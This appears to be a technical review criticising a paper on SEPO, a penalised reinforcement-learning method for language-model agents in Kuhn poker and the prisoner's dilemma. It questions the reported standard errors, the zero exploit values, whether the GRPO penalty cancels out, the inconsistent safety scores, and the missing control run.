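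The test was small for a game with this much luck. Twenty episodes of six hands make 120 hands per adversary and 240 in total. Each hand ends with a player winning or losing 1 or 2 chips, so when the average is near zero, the standard deviation per hand is at least about 1 and the standard error at least 0.065. The paper reports standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05 for its exploit values, which is too low for independent hands. With a more typical standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.1. The difference between the base model's 0.705 and the final 0.847 could easily be chance, but the rise from 0.000 to 0.847 is too large to be chance.

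Four of the eight exploit values for Kuhn poker are exactly 0.000, which looks suspicious because an average over 240 random results would rarely be exactly zero even once. The program probably records negative values as zero, in which case a zero means only that the adversaries didn't come out ahead.

One of those adversaries was the near-equilibrium player, which doesn't try to exploit mistakes, and the other always bets. A player with an obvious weakness can get a zero against both. Suppose an agent bets only with the king, calls with the king or queen, and otherwise passes or folds. It wins a third of a chip per hand from the player who always bets, and it breaks even with an equilibrium player if they take turns going first. But it never bluffs, and an opponent who notices can take advantage:

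- With the king, the opponent bets, and wins 2 chips from the queen and 1 from the jack, an average of 1.5.
- With the queen, the opponent folds to any bet, because a bet always means the king. It loses 1 chip to the king and wins 1 from the jack, an average of 0.
- With the jack, the opponent gives up and loses 1 chip.

The opponent averages (1.5 + 0 − 1)/3, or a sixth of a chip per hand. This is close to the exploitability of 0.170 that Li and colleagues measured for the standard search program.

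Qwen's own results rule out equilibrium play more directly. At step 75, the checkpoint with the zero, Qwen lost 0.267 chips per hand to the training pool. An equilibrium player loses nothing on average if it plays both seats equally, and only 1/18 of a chip per hand if it always goes first. The training pool has three opponents, so the figure comes from 360 hands and has a standard error of about 0.08, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The best possible opponent would win at least as much as the average opponent in the pool, so Qwen's exploitability is around 0.27 or more, compared with 0.458 for random play. The table shows only that one chosen checkpoint did not lose, on average, to two particular opponents.

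For this game, Arumugam and colleagues could have calculated the best response directly, without a pool, from 100 samples of the model's play in each of the 12 situations, or 1,200 decisions. If the model's play depends on earlier hands in the episode, they could repeat the calculation for a few different histories.

In Kuhn poker, the weights for collusion and harm are zero, so the safety score should equal the payoff minus 1.5 times the exploit value. After fine-tuning, Gemma's payoff and exploit value are both 0.000, which should give a safety score of zero, but the table gives −0.931. Either something else enters the score or the numbers come from different tests.

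### Whether the penalty did anything

GRPO compares each game's score with the average for its group, so a penalty that is the same for every game has no effect on training. If two games score 3 and 5 points in some round, their average is 4 and they differ from it by −1 and +1. A penalty of 2 on both lowers the scores to 1 and 3 and the average to 2, so the differences stay the same.

Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem well, and say they avoid it by calculating the exploit penalty afresh for each game. But their printed algorithm calculates one penalty per training opponent and subtracts it from every game in the group. They also argue that comparing the games round by round keeps the penalty from cancelling, but it still cancels because all the games carry the same penalty within any one round. The penalties influenced the models only if the program follows the text rather than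 the printed algorithm, which can only be checked in the code. If it follows the printed algorithm, SEPO is ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's own payoff.

The experiment meant to show that the round-by-round version is necessary provides little evidence that it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, the version that compares whole games ended with an exploit value of 0.33 ± 0.02, and the round-by-round version reached 0.312 ± 0.011. The difference is smaller than the stated uncertainty. Neither value matches those elsewhere in the paper, where no base model in this game scores below 0.625.

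Arumugam and colleagues list an improvement over training on payoff alone as one of their contributions, but their tables include only the base model, the fine-tuned model and SEPO. Repeating the run with the penalty weight set to zero would provide the missing control and show whether the penalty makes any difference. One run in Kuhn poker took 13 hours on one GPU, so eight seeds with the penalty and eight without would take about 208 GPU-hours.
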